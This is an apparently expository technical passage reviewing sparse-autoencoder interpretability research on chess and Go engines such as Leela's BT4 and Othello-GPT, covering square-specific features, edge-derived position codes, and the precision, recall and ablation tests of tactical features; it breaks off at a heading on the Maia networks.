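### Evidence from engines

The published engine dictionaries can't show 64 copies of a feature, one per square, because Poupart trained only per-square dictionaries, as did Lin and colleagues. Their results are relevant to the other half of the argument, that the network uses the same direction for a feature on many squares.

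For convolutional networks, the best evidence comes from the factorisation by McGrath and colleagues. It used only 36 factors for a board of 64 squares, too few to give even one pattern a separate factor for each square. Yet individual factors showed diagonal moves or attack counts across the board. Poupart shows features that are active on different squares in different positions, but the published examples are hand-picked, and he doesn't measure how evenly the features cover the board.

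For BT4, Lin and colleagues wrote and checked rules for several features. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active. A first-layer feature that marks enemy knights had 100 per cent precision and recall in a sample capped at 1,000 activations. Separate features for knights on different squares would each have had much lower recall. This is an easy case because the input has a plane for enemy knights.

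In the last layer, one feature marks the target square of the move that BT4 rates highest, with a precision of 99.2 per cent and a recall of 78.7 per cent, so it covers most such squares by itself. A feature for the source square has a precision of 88 per cent but a recall of only 1.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. The split could be by piece type, kind of move or location. A feature confined to one square would have a recall of about 1.6 per cent if source squares were evenly spread, but many other divisions would give a similar figure, and the paper doesn't break recall down by square.

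In one experiment, Lin and colleagues tested whether a direction keeps its meaning when moved to another square. In a position where White can mate with Qxh7, a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank is active on g7 but not on h7, because a knight on g7 blocks the rook. When they copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, BT4's probability for the mating move fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent, as one would expect if the network now treated h7 as defended. The result supports a shared meaning for this feature on these two squares, but the experiment covers only neighbouring squares in a single position.

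Outside chess and Go, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. In some of the network's channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. The same channel works for every square on the board, but pushes in another direction need another channel, as expected when a network shares weights across shifts but not rotations.

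### Directions in a network without convolutions

Othello-GPT has no separate vector for each square. It is an eight-layer transformer, trained on 20 million games, that reads an Othello game as a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. It never receives a board. At each move, a single vector of 512 numbers has to contain the state of all 64 squares, so a dictionary trained on these vectors is a whole-board dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes SAEs of this type for language models of chess and Othello. For chess, such a dictionary needs 768 features to have one for each combination of the 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares.

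Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether such directions are related. They started with three linear probes per square, which determine whether the square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc. The 192 probes identify square contents with 99 per cent accuracy, but listing them doesn't show any relation between the directions for "own disc on d3" and "own disc on e3".

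Their alternative probe has a code r for each square, with 52 numbers, and a code f for each of the three states, with two. A linear map M turns the network's vector h into a small table B = M(h), and the score for state c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c.

If B were the sum of each square's code times the code for its state, and the square codes were all at right angles with length 1, multiplying B by the code for d3 would cancel every other square and leave the code for d3's state. Each square code has only 52 numbers, so the 64 codes have to overlap somewhat. The probe still reaches 99 per cent accuracy, using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes.

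Lee and colleagues tested whether any compression of the 192 directions would work, as it would if they occupied fewer dimensions than their number suggests. They used truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that makes no distinction between squares and states. With as many parameters as their probe, it reached only 85 per cent. The square codes also reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of a code's nearest neighbours belong to adjacent squares, and the row and column distances between two squares explain 54 per cent of the variance in how similar their codes are. That figure was 24 per cent in a control that replaced the network's activations with random vectors, so part of the geometry comes from the probe and from the statistics of Othello positions.

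The related directions in Othello-GPT share a structure, so 64 square codes and three state codes can describe them in place of 192 unrelated entries. Unlike the related directions in a convolutional network's joined vector, they are not exact copies in separate blocks. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself computes with this structure. When they altered the codes to change the network's internal board, its predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors, but the 192 separate directions worked about equally well. They trained no SAE, although they suggest that some SAE features might represent combinations of this kind. Their method also requires the researcher to know in advance which parts to look for. Squares and pieces are an obvious guess for a board game, but tactical patterns have no such obvious parts.

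### Finding copies

In a whole-board dictionary for a convolutional network, the simplest test for copied features is to shift one feature's direction across the board and compare it with another's. The direction's 64 blocks all move by the same number of files and ranks, and any that leave the board are discarded. A cosine similarity close to 1 for some shift suggests that the two features are copies.

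*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) applies the same principle to rotations and reflections of images, and measures how closely two features are related by their highest cosine similarity over all the transformations. A chessboard allows 225 shifts, of up to seven squares either way in each dimension. With 131,072 features there are 8.6 billion pairs, so a full search takes about 1.9 trillion comparisons. Comparing only the block where each feature is strongest takes much less computation, but misses features that spread evenly over several squares.

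A second test is to run the network on a position and a shifted copy of it, and check whether one feature's activation on the original equals another's on the copy. This works poorly for full chess positions, because shifting them pushes pieces off the board and puts pawns on impossible ranks. It works better for endgames with few pieces, and better still in Go.

The test is also useful for per-square dictionaries, with activation maps in place of single strengths. These dictionaries can contain a different kind of repetition. For example, one feature may mark a king and another the square to its left. Their maps are shifted versions of each other, but the underlying square vectors differ, and neither feature is strictly a copy.

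In transformers, where copies need not be exact shifts, it may help to look at which features are active together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) showed that SAEs often divide a continuous concept, such as temperature, among features that each cover part of its range. The researchers regrouped these features by looking for pairs that are active together more or less often than the rest of the dictionary would explain. On synthetic data the groups matched the true ones, and they warn that similar directions alone may not be enough to find the groups. They studied language models and synthetic data, not engines, but a set of 64 features for the square of the player's own king would stand out clearly in such an analysis, because exactly one of them should be active on every board. Copies of a rook-attack feature would look different, since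 a rook attacks several squares in a line and so activates several copies at once.

### Remedies and what they cost

Per-square training is the only remedy that the two main engine papers use. It takes little compute and removes the need for copies of a feature across squares, but the dictionary can still learn features tied to one square. Poupart found at least one that is active mostly on a1. A per-square dictionary also can't combine information from different squares unless the network has already done so, and it can record a fact about the whole board on many squares at once. In the positions that Lin and colleagues sampled with a value above 0.8, BT4's feature for a high value was active on 41.6 per cent of the squares. A whole-board dictionary could record the same fact with a single strength.

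The same approach works for convolutional networks that process images. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, took vectors from ten positions in each training image and trained SAEs on the individual vectors. The features included detectors for curves in orientations that no single neuron covered. The SAEs didn't have to relearn a feature for each place in the image, but they still needed separate features for curves at different angles. Gorton also sampled positions with large activations more often, to avoid using compute on empty backgrounds. A similar rule might suit boards with many quiet squares, but it could neglect features that are important but weak.

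Per-square dictionaries don't always improve on the network's own channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes SAEs trained on single squares of a convolutional network with 32 channels. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best SAE features for the player's actions scored 5.9 per cent lower on average than the best single channels. A dictionary has little left to separate when single channels already represent clear concepts.

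A convolutional dictionary would give each feature a direction for every square in a small window, and add all of them to the reconstruction wherever the feature is active. A pattern that leaves traces on several neighbouring squares could then be one feature instead of several. With 2,048 features and a 3×3 window, the dictionary needs 9.4 million weights. A 15×15 window is large enough to reach any square from any other, which makes the dictionary equivalent to a whole-board one whose copies of each feature share their weights. This version needs 236 million weights, compared with 4.3 billion without sharing. But windows overlap, so several features on neighbouring squares can explain the same activation, and the encoder has to choose between them. Tied weights also force a pattern to look the same at the edge as in the centre, a constraint the network itself doesn't have. Neither Poupart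 nor Lin and colleagues tried such a dictionary.

Averaging also avoids the problem. For Maia-2, a chess transformer that imitates players of different strengths, *Playing Dumb* (2026) averages the activations over the network's eight tokens and trains SAEs with 16,384 features on the resulting vectors of 1,024 numbers. This gives one vector per chess position without multiplying the number of weights, but the average doesn't show which token a value came from.

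None of these methods merges features that are rotations or reflections of each other. This matters most in Go, where a per-point dictionary could need up to eight versions of an asymmetric pattern, and a whole-board dictionary up to 8 × 361 = 2,888. The rules of chess are left-right symmetric once neither side can castle, so a chess dictionary might contain pairs of mirrored features.

Gorton's group crosscoder deals with this by training on all versions of an input together. It uses the activations for an original image to predict those for 32 rotated and reflected versions, so each feature comes with a description of how it changes. On a layer of InceptionV1, it sorted features into families that earlier researchers had proposed, and it showed that line detectors look the same after half a turn, while curve detectors look the same only after a full turn. This method makes the decoder 32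 times as large. For Go, where each position has eight rotated and reflected versions, the decoder would be eight times as large, and the network would have to evaluate every position eight times.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, train the SAE to give all versions of an input, such as its rotations, the same feature strengths, and learn a separate matrix that converts the activations of one version into those of another. On images of simple shapes, the matrix explained more than 97 per cent of the variance in the rotated activations for all three networks tested. The features were more useful than those of ordinary SAEs for answering questions about the images, such as whether a particular shape was present, even though the reconstructions were worse. An ordinary SAE with four times as many features, enough for a separate copy of each feature in four orientations,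 still did worse on these questions.

Erdogan and Lucic tested their method on images, not on engines. A learned matrix would be unnecessary for shifts on a board, since a convolutional network moves its vectors in a known way, at least away from the edges. How a Go network's activations change under rotation is less certain. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, which encourages symmetric activations but doesn't enforce them, and AlphaZero did not train this way. Before tying features across rotations, a researcher would have to check how closely the network's activations follow this symmetry.

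## Features that respond to one square

Poupart's per-square dictionary contains a feature that is active mostly on a1. Both the convolutional network and the dictionary apply the same weights to every square, but the edge of the board provides the information that distinguishes a1.

### How the edge marks a square

A 3×3 convolution at a1 needs values from eight neighbours, but only three of them are on the board. The network uses zeros for the other five, a practice called zero padding. One of Leela's input planes makes these zeros easy to detect. In lczerolens, Poupart's Python library for studying Leela's networks, the last of the 112 input planes is 1 on every square in every position, so a zero in this plane always means "off the board".

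Suppose one channel of the first convolution computes

y = ReLU(1 − left − below),

where "left" and "below" are the values of this plane on the two neighbouring squares. On a1 both neighbours are missing, so y = 1. On the rest of the a-file and the rest of the first rank, one neighbour is missing, so y = 0. Everywhere else the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The channel is active on a1 alone, although its weights are the same on all 64 squares.

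The second convolution can copy this mark one square diagonally to b2, the third can copy it to c3, and the fourth to d4. Every square is within three king moves of a corner, so four convolutions are enough to give each square a mark of its own. In Leela's network, the fourth convolution is in the second residual block. The centre of a 19×19 Go board is nine king moves from the corners, so a mark takes ten convolutions to reach it. The tenth convolution is in the fifth block.

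AlphaGo's designers included a plane of ones to help the network detect the edges of the board, according to Modern Descartes' *How to Detect Edges using ConvNets*. A 5×5 filter on that plane can count the points that lie off the board: none when the filter is centred in the middle of the board, five on the second line, and 16 in a corner.

Research on image networks confirms that convolutions can use the edge in this way. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right of a larger image. A network with a single 5×5 filter learned to tell the two locations apart perfectly.

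Networks also learn location when their task doesn't require it. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of two networks trained to recognise objects, then trained a small extra layer to predict how far each point was from the left side of the image. For a residual network, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true locations. For VGG, an older design, it was 0.74, and for the raw image 0.01. Using only VGG's first group of layers gave 0.10, and using only its fifth gave 0.66, as one would expect if information about location spreads inward from the edges with depth.

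Removing the padding from VGG lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, but the comparison is confounded because VGG was trained with padding. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues conclude more firmly that networks without padding can't encode position. Neither Poupart nor Lin and colleagues report such a test on Leela.

A transformer has no padding. Without information about position, its attention layers treat the squares as an unordered set, so shuffling the 64 input vectors would only shuffle the outputs. Leela's transformers get this information from their square codes and from attention adjusted to the board's geometry.

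One BT4 feature appears to depend on a square's place on the board, which determines whether the square is light or dark. Lin and colleagues found an attention feature in the eighth layer that is active only on squares of the same colour as the one the player's own king stands on. Its precision is 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for squares chosen at random, but its recall is only 8.6 per cent. None of the verified features they list is fixed to one square, but the list is a selection.

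### Poupart's a1 feature

In an appendix on unwanted features, Poupart shows the a1 feature's heatmap on two boards. One is among the 16 examples that activate the feature most strongly, and he chose the other arbitrarily. He describes the feature as mostly active on a1, but sometimes "dead" or active in a different pattern. "Dead" here must mean inactive on a given board, since a feature that was never active would have no strongest examples.

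The feature also appears on a8 when the heatmap is flipped to match the network's view, but this is probably the same response. When Black is to move, lczerolens by default flips the heatmap back before drawing it, so activity on the network's a1 appears on the diagram's a8. It also draws the board from the side of the player to move, which puts a8 in the lower right corner for Black. The feature can then seem to jump from the left of the picture to the right, although nothing has changed inside the network.

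The boards on which the feature is inactive are harder to explain, because a feature that encoded only a1 would be active there in every position. Pieces near the corner may change the square vector enough to reduce the feature's strength to zero. Or the feature may respond to something common on a1, such as the player's own unmoved rook. Two boards aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Poupart doesn't report how often the feature is active on a1 or how many such features the dictionary contains.

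### Blinking between colours

A feature can behave differently for White and Black, a related problem that Poupart calls "blinking." He attributes it to the board being flipped when Black is to move.

When White has a rook on a1 and it is White's turn, a feature for own rooks is active. After White advances a pawn on the other side of the board, the rook counts as an opponent's, so the feature is inactive until Black has replied. The feature therefore switches on and off during the game even though the rook never moves.

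Turning the heatmap back restores the ranks, so a feature for enemy rooks appears on the correct square of the diagram, but "own" and "opponent's" are still swapped. If a feature is instead tied to a location, such as the network's a1, its activity stays there, and turning the heatmap back makes it alternate between a1 and a8 on the diagram.

Blinking matters especially for Poupart's method because his dictionary compares a starting position with a later one. If the later position is an odd number of plies away, the other player is to move, and much of the difference between the two sets of activations comes from the flip. He suggests that when Black is to move in the starting position, Black should also be to move in the later one.

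### Why such features are unwanted

Poupart objects that square-specific features are "over-generic". A feature that is active on a1 almost regardless of the pieces reveals very little about the position. He would like to remove such features, along with those tied to one game continuation.

Single-square features can lower the training loss even if they're useless for understanding the game. Suppose the vectors from a1 differ from all the others by a constant vector of length u. The decoder's constant, b, is the same for every square, so it can't account for the difference. If no other feature does, the difference adds u² to the error on each a1 vector. A feature pointing in the right direction, with strength u − λ/2, lowers the loss on each of these vectors by (u − λ/2)². Adding the feature therefore lowers the loss whenever u is greater than λ/2, whether or not the difference affects the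 choice of move.

A feature that responds to only one square would be active on one input in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, so Poupart's checks for dead and overactive features would both miss it. Subtracting each square's average vector before training would remove the incentive to learn such features, but it would also remove any constant code for a square's location that the network uses.

Researchers sometimes want features tied to one square. The blog post *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* describes a score for how well a dictionary covers about 1,000 properties of the board, such as "Is one of my knights on F3?". The networks in that project keep the whole board in a single vector, so a feature for a knight has to specify the square.

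### The squares a move uses

A network doesn't necessarily need a feature for each square to indicate which piece moves and where it goes. In the current convolutional format that Leela Chess Zero documents, the policy head computes 80 numbers for each square and uses 73 of them, one for each kind of move that can start there. Each number's place in the grid identifies the source square, so the head can select a rook move from a1 without a feature for a1. But a few rules, such as castling and the pawn's two-square advance, depend on absolute location.

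BT4 computes each move's score from the vectors of its source and target squares, so the last-layer features for the source and target squares of the highest-rated move are especially relevant. Lin and colleagues counted a feature as active on a square only if its strength there exceeded a tenth of its maximum.

Precision and recall help distinguish these features from one that always marks the same square. The first three rows of the table show the expected values if moves start equally often from all 64 squares, and the last two show the measured values.

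| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always active on a1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Active on the source square, wherever it is | 100% | 100% |
| Active on a1, but only if the move starts there | 100% | 1.6% |
| BT4's source-square feature | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| BT4's target-square feature | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The target-square feature clearly responds to whichever square the move ends on. If it were confined to one square, it could respond only to the moves that end there, which would be far fewer than 78.7 per cent. The source-square feature doesn't simply mark a fixed square either, since its precision would then be close to 1.6 per cent. Its low recall could still mean that it responds only to moves from one particular square. Counting its activations on each square would show whether it does.

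In 1,000 random positions, Lin and colleagues also calculated how much each feature affects the probability of the top move, and what share of the total effect comes from features on the move's source and target squares. For the most influential features, this share rises with depth and is close to 100 per cent in the last layer. Much of this follows from BT4's design, because after the last layer no information passes between squares before the policy head scores the moves. A feature on any other square can therefore affect the top move's probability only by changing the scores of other moves.

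### Telling a position code from an artefact

The simplest test of a suspected position code is to count how often the feature is active on each square over many boards, using the network's coordinates so that the flip doesn't mix a1 with a8. A high count on a1 isn't enough, because the player to move often has a rook there. The test also has to compare boards where that player has a rook on a1, boards with another piece there, and boards where the square is empty. A position code should be active on a1 in all three groups, while a rook feature should be active there only in the first group, and should also be active on other squares where that player has a rook.

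Poupart doesn't publish such counts for individual features, but he reports the entropy of activity over the squares, which is low when a feature concentrates on few of them. For the whole dictionary it is 2.25. He doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but this value matches an even spread over nine or ten squares with natural logarithms, or about five with base 2. Either way, activity is quite concentrated. However, a feature for pawns about to promote would also have a low entropy, as would a rare feature with few recorded activations.

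Moving the pieces gives stronger evidence of whether a feature is a position code or represents a piece or pattern. If all the pieces in a sparse endgame shift one file to the right, a position code stays on a1, while a feature for a piece or pattern moves to b1. Mirroring the board left to right also works with more pieces, if neither side can castle. But a feature for an asymmetric pattern may then disappear instead of moving to the mirrored square, so only a feature that stays on a1 gives a clear result.

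To test why a feature blinks, a researcher can swap the colours of all the pieces, turn the ranks upside down, and give the move to the other player. If the previous positions and castling rights are changed in the same way, the lczerolens code produces the same input except for one plane that records whether Black is to move. A feature whose activation changes under this test depends on colour. If a feature blinks during a game but stays the same under this test, it blinks because the input alternates between the two players' points of view.

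None of these tests shows whether a position code comes from training. To check, a researcher can train a second dictionary on a network of the same design with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Another language model wrote descriptions of the features and then used them to predict where the features were active. These predictions often scored similarly for random and trained networks. But the random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, and they didn't become more abstract in deeper layers.

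A feature for a single square could be the board-game counterpart of a feature for a single token. Kayhan and van Gemert found that image networks with random convolutions can also reveal location, but only fairly near the edge. No square on a chessboard is far from the edge, so an untrained Leela network might well produce a feature for a1 too. If it did, finding such a feature in the trained network would be weak evidence that training had created a code for a1.

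Comparing trained and random networks requires a suitable measure. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) reports better results for a trained language model than for a random one on most measures that use labelled concepts. The random model scored higher on one of them, possibly because its probes were less accurate to begin with. For a1, the relevant measure is the number of single-square features in each dictionary. The random weights should also have the same average and variance as the trained ones, as in two of the variants that Heap and colleagues tested, because the scale of the activations affects how many features are active.

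Even a learned position code might have no effect on play. According to Poupart, reviewers criticised his paper for not showing how its features affect move choice. Queenside castling would be a good test for the a1 feature because it requires a rook on a1. If the network uses the feature for castling, removing it should lower the probability of castling queenside but leave the probability of castling kingside largely unchanged.

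## Features for threats, captures and tactics

After training, the features are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher runs the network and the dictionary on many positions, collects the inputs on which the feature is strongest, and draws its activation map on those boards. If the boards have something in common, such as a rook that can give check, that becomes the proposed meaning. The researcher then needs to test it, either against a stated rule or by removing the feature.

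People still do most of the work of naming features by hand. Lin and colleagues found that language models struggle to name features reliably, even when given the position and the active squares. Poupart thinks a person may have to stay involved, because otherwise one black box would be used to explain another. As a result, only a tiny share of the features in these dictionaries have published names.

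### Protection and rook threats

Poupart illustrates two features that he picked by hand from the 2,048 in his main dictionary. He shows each on two boards taken from the 16 inputs that activated it most.

He links the first feature to protection. On one board, it is active on a king, on a traditionally safe place for that king, and on the path between them. On the other, Black's king is in serious danger, and he suggests that bringing the queen back might be a safe move.

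The second feature seems to him to represent a rook threat. On one board, a black rook should move to the highlighted square, where it would give check. On the other, a white rook should take a knight. He notes that the feature is active for both colours. A feature for the rooks of the player to move would be active for both, since Leela's input presents every position from that player's side.

These boards fit other interpretations of the features equally well. Both rook examples involve a move the rook should make, so the feature might mark the target of a good rook move, or of the best move by any piece. Threats and good moves often coincide, but a rook can also attack a well-defended pawn that it should not capture. Boards like that, and boards where the best rook move threatens nothing, would help show whether the feature marks threats or good moves. Similarly, the protection feature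 might mark squares the king is likely to use soon.

The top 16 activations are also a very small sample. If a feature is active on 1 per cent of the squares in 20,000 positions, it has 12,800 activations, and the top 16 are one in 800 of them. The others could follow a different pattern or none. With 2,048 features to choose from, a few will probably have some top boards that share a theme by coincidence, especially a theme as common as an active rook.

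Each of Poupart's inputs also combines a square's vectors from two positions, so a feature may be responding to something in the other position. He recommends interpreting the two positions as a pair in future work.

In his examples, some features are strongly active on tactically important squares in at least a few positions. This is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis about each, but he checked neither feature against a rule, so nobody knows how often the proposed names are right.

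### Rules for BT4's features

Lin and colleagues wrote rules for 21 of the 491,520 features in their BT4 dictionaries and measured how well the squares where each feature was active matched its rule. The table shows nine of the 21 features. Those labelled "MLP" come from transcoders, and those labelled "attention" come from the sparse replacements for BT4's attention modules.

| Feature | Layer and module | Rule for an active square | Precision | Recall |
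|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 1, MLP | An enemy knight stands there | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn | 1, MLP | An own pawn stands there | 100% | 100% |
| Capture by an own pawn | 7, MLP | An own pawn can capture an enemy piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Queen exchange | 6, MLP | A queen exchange is possible there | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Mate threat by the enemy queen | 2, MLP | The enemy queen threatens mate in one there | 67.0% | 10.0% |
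| Check that costs a rook or queen | 4, MLP | A skewer hits an own rook or queen there | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Mating square for own queen or rook | 14, MLP | An own queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Check threat on a half-open file | 9, attention | An enemy rook or queen could give check there within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Own bishop's moves | 9, attention | An own bishop can reach the square | 98.7% | 85.8% |

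The pawn-capture feature has a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 86.6 per cent. If it is active on 1,000 squares, one of the player's pawns can capture an enemy piece on 970 of them, and the other 30 are errors. Such a capture is possible on about 1,120 squares in total, so the feature misses about 150. Because the researchers capped each sample at 1,000 activations, sampling error alone can shift a precision near 70 per cent by about three points either way.

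Recall also depends on which boards the sample includes. A sample of only boards on which the feature was active somewhere would leave out those where it missed the pattern completely, so recall would look too high. The source-square feature's recall of 1.7 per cent suggests that the sample wasn't restricted in this way. Every position has exactly one source square for BT4's top move, so on boards where that feature is active, a precision of 88 per cent would imply a recall of at least 88 per cent.

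The tests don't always match the features' names. The feature for mating squares is tested with a rule about checks, and most checks aren't mate, so its precision for actual mating squares is at most 64.5 per cent and probably much lower.

The rule for the feature described as a check that costs a rook or queen is narrower than that name. It covers only skewers, in which a piece checks the king along a line and captures the rook or queen behind it once the king moves. A knight can also win a rook with a fork, by attacking the king and the rook at the same time. If the feature also responds to forks, those responses count as errors under the rule even though they fit the name.

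The published rule also doesn't match the description of the feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It mentions an enemy knight instead of a rook, which may be an error, or the rule may cover only knights that a rook defends. The feature scored 99.3 per cent for precision and 23.8 per cent for recall. Lin and colleagues call their rule language intentionally concise rather than fully formal, so a reader can't reconstruct every test from the descriptions alone.

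### Why recall is low

When the mate-threat feature is active on a square, there is a real mate threat there 67 per cent of the time, but the feature's recall is only 10 per cent, so it misses nine in ten mate threats. Besides feature splitting, Lin and colleagues suggest absorption as a cause of low recall, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases.

If they are right, other features should be active on the missed squares. They give some evidence for this in a different position, where BT4 finds the move Qc4+. There they identify another feature for mate threats by the enemy queen, from the same second-layer dictionary. They don't report its recall, so it's unclear how many of the missed threats it covers. A direct test would collect all the features with a similar meaning and count the squares on which at least one is active. If the combined recall stayed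 near 15 per cent, splitting would explain little.

A broad feature can be active at the same time as a narrower one. BT4's fourteenth layer has a feature for capturing a pawn with check, whose recall is 7.7 per cent, and a much broader feature for checks by the player's own queen or rook. In the mate-in-one position that Lin and colleagues study most closely, both are active on h7.

The method itself can also reduce recall. Each dictionary keeps only the 30 strongest features on a square, so a mate-threat feature that ranks thirty-first counts as inactive. A feature must also reach the activity threshold, which is a tenth of its maximum strength. If the maximum is 20, a strength of 1.5 on a real mate threat counts as a miss.

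Splitting can't explain low precision. A feature that detected only mate threats on h7 would miss most mate threats, but all its active squares would satisfy the general rule for mate threats. A third of the actual feature's active squares don't satisfy that rule. Lin and colleagues point out that their test is strict, because it counts a weak activation on an irrelevant square as a full error. Repeating the test with higher activation thresholds would show whether the errors are mostly weak activations.

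Another possibility is that the feature is misnamed, because the second layer is too early to recognise mate. To do that, the network has to establish that the king can't escape and that nothing can capture the queen or block the check. A feature this early might respond to a simpler pattern, such as an enemy queen that can reach a square beside the king with another piece's support. That pattern often means mate but not always, and some mates don't fit it, so both precision and recall would be low.

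### How often the rules hold by chance

Precision means little without knowing what share of all squares satisfy the rule. BT4's king-colour feature has perfect precision, but that is only twice the precision of randomly chosen squares. A position seldom has more than two enemy knights on its 64 squares, so randomly chosen squares would satisfy the knight rule at most about 3 per cent of the time. The knight feature's precision is at least 32 times that.

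Mate threats are much rarer. If one position in 20 contained a single square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one, random squares would satisfy the rule 0.08 per cent of the time. The mate-threat feature's precision of 67 per cent is more than 850 times as high. By this measure, the feature provides far stronger evidence than the king-colour feature, despite its lower precision.

Random squares are an easy comparison for a tactical feature, because nearly any feature related to the king's safety would score higher. A harder comparison would be all the squares beside the king that the enemy queen attacks. If 30 per cent of those were mate threats, a feature that detected only queen attacks near the king would reach 30 per cent. Comparisons with simpler rules like this would show how much of each tactic a feature captures, but Lin and colleagues don't report any.

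The king-colour feature also shows that a correct rule can leave out most of a feature's meaning. Its recall is 8.6 per cent, yet in the published example it is active on every square of the right colour. If that example is typical, the feature covers half the board in about one position in twelve and is inactive in the rest. The rule doesn't describe what the positions that activate the feature have in common.

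### Ratings by chess players

The 21 rules cover features that the researchers already thought they understood. Three players' blind ratings are a broader check on whether features look meaningful. The players scored both consistency and complexity from 1 to 5.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse attention feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

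The attention features may have been at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues hid which squares contributed to each activation, to keep the comparison blind. A feature for bishop moves is easier to recognise if an arrow connects its active square to the bishop.

The comparison with neurons supports using transcoders for BT4's MLPs. It doesn't show whether sparse attention features are easier to interpret than BT4's original attention heads, because the players didn't rate the heads. The researchers left them out on the grounds that an original head's attention pattern shows only where information comes from, whereas a sparse attention feature also reflects what that information is.

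A feature can also score high on consistency even if the pattern players see is not what activates it. A feature that marks every enemy knight deserves a 5, but so does one whose top boards all show a rook near the king for reasons unrelated to rooks. The complexity scores are below the middle of the scale for all three kinds of unit, so most of the patterns the players saw were probably fairly simple.

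### Removing a feature

The rules and ratings don't show whether BT4 uses a feature to choose its move. To test this, Lin and colleagues intervene in the residual stream, the 1,024 numbers per square to which every module adds its output.

Their dictionaries decompose the computations of the modules, not the residual stream. If a fact stays in the stream from the input onwards and no module adds it again, it need not have a feature in any of the 30 dictionaries. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* instead trained SAEs on the residual stream of chess and Othello language models after the sixth layer, where linear probes could accurately identify many properties of the board.

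A transcoder feature's contribution still ends up in the stream, so an experimenter can change it there. If a feature has strength a and direction w on some square, and h is the stream's vector at that point, the new vector is

h̃ = h + α a w.

With α = −1, the feature's contribution disappears. With α = 1 it doubles, and with α = −2 its opposite takes its place. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the feature's effect on a move m is

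Eff(m) = P(m | h̃) − P(m | h),

the change in the probability that BT4 gives to the move.

The clearest result comes from the position where White can mate with Qxh7. BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, but here it ranks the pawn capture fxg7+ slightly higher. White's pawn on g2 seems unrelated to the mate. Lin and colleagues removed the contribution of the own-pawn feature on g2, and in a separate test they took the pawn off the board.

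| Move | Original position | Pawn feature removed on g2 | Pawn removed from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7, mate | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The effect on the mating move is 61.8 percentage points (90.6 − 28.8). Removing the feature has almost the same result as removing the pawn, which is strong evidence that BT4 uses this direction to represent the pawn on g2.

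BT4 gives each move a score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, so a move's probability also depends on the scores of the other moves. The mating move's score rose from 2.04 to 3.53, which by itself would have raised its probability to about 64 per cent. The rest of the increase came from lower scores for the other moves.

The reason the pawn matters is less certain. Lin and colleagues suggest that it makes White's queen on h3 look protected, so BT4 chooses a more cautious move. They found that removing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37 per cent, and that this second feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected, with a correlation of 0.52. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, with α = −2, the probability of the mating move rose by only 3.62 per cent. The probability of Qxd7 also rose,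 by 2.03 per cent, whereas removing the pawn feature had reduced it almost to zero. The queen-exchange feature therefore seems to account for little of the pawn's effect.

Removing one feature can understate a concept's importance if other features carry the same information. In one position, White's mate depends on the bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in the second, eighth and ninth layers, carry to h7 the information that the bishop controls that square. Their directions have cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random directions. When the researchers stopped all three from taking information from d3, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75 to 23.35 per cent. Subtracting each feature's contribution twice reduced the probability to 0.7 per cent.

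The second result is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because α = −2 may create activations that never occur in a real game. To defend settings in this range, Lin and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2 for ten random features in each of 100 positions. The probability of the top move changed almost linearly with α, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. This suggests that the network doesn't usually break down at α = −2, but it doesn't rule out a breakdown when three similar features change together, as they did in the second result.

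A useful control would be to remove a random direction of the same length as the pawn feature's contribution. If that barely changed the move probabilities, it would show that the effect depends on the direction removed. Lin and colleagues don't report this control, but the effect closely matches that of removing the real pawn, so it is unlikely to be accidental in this case.

### Tactical features in the Maia networks

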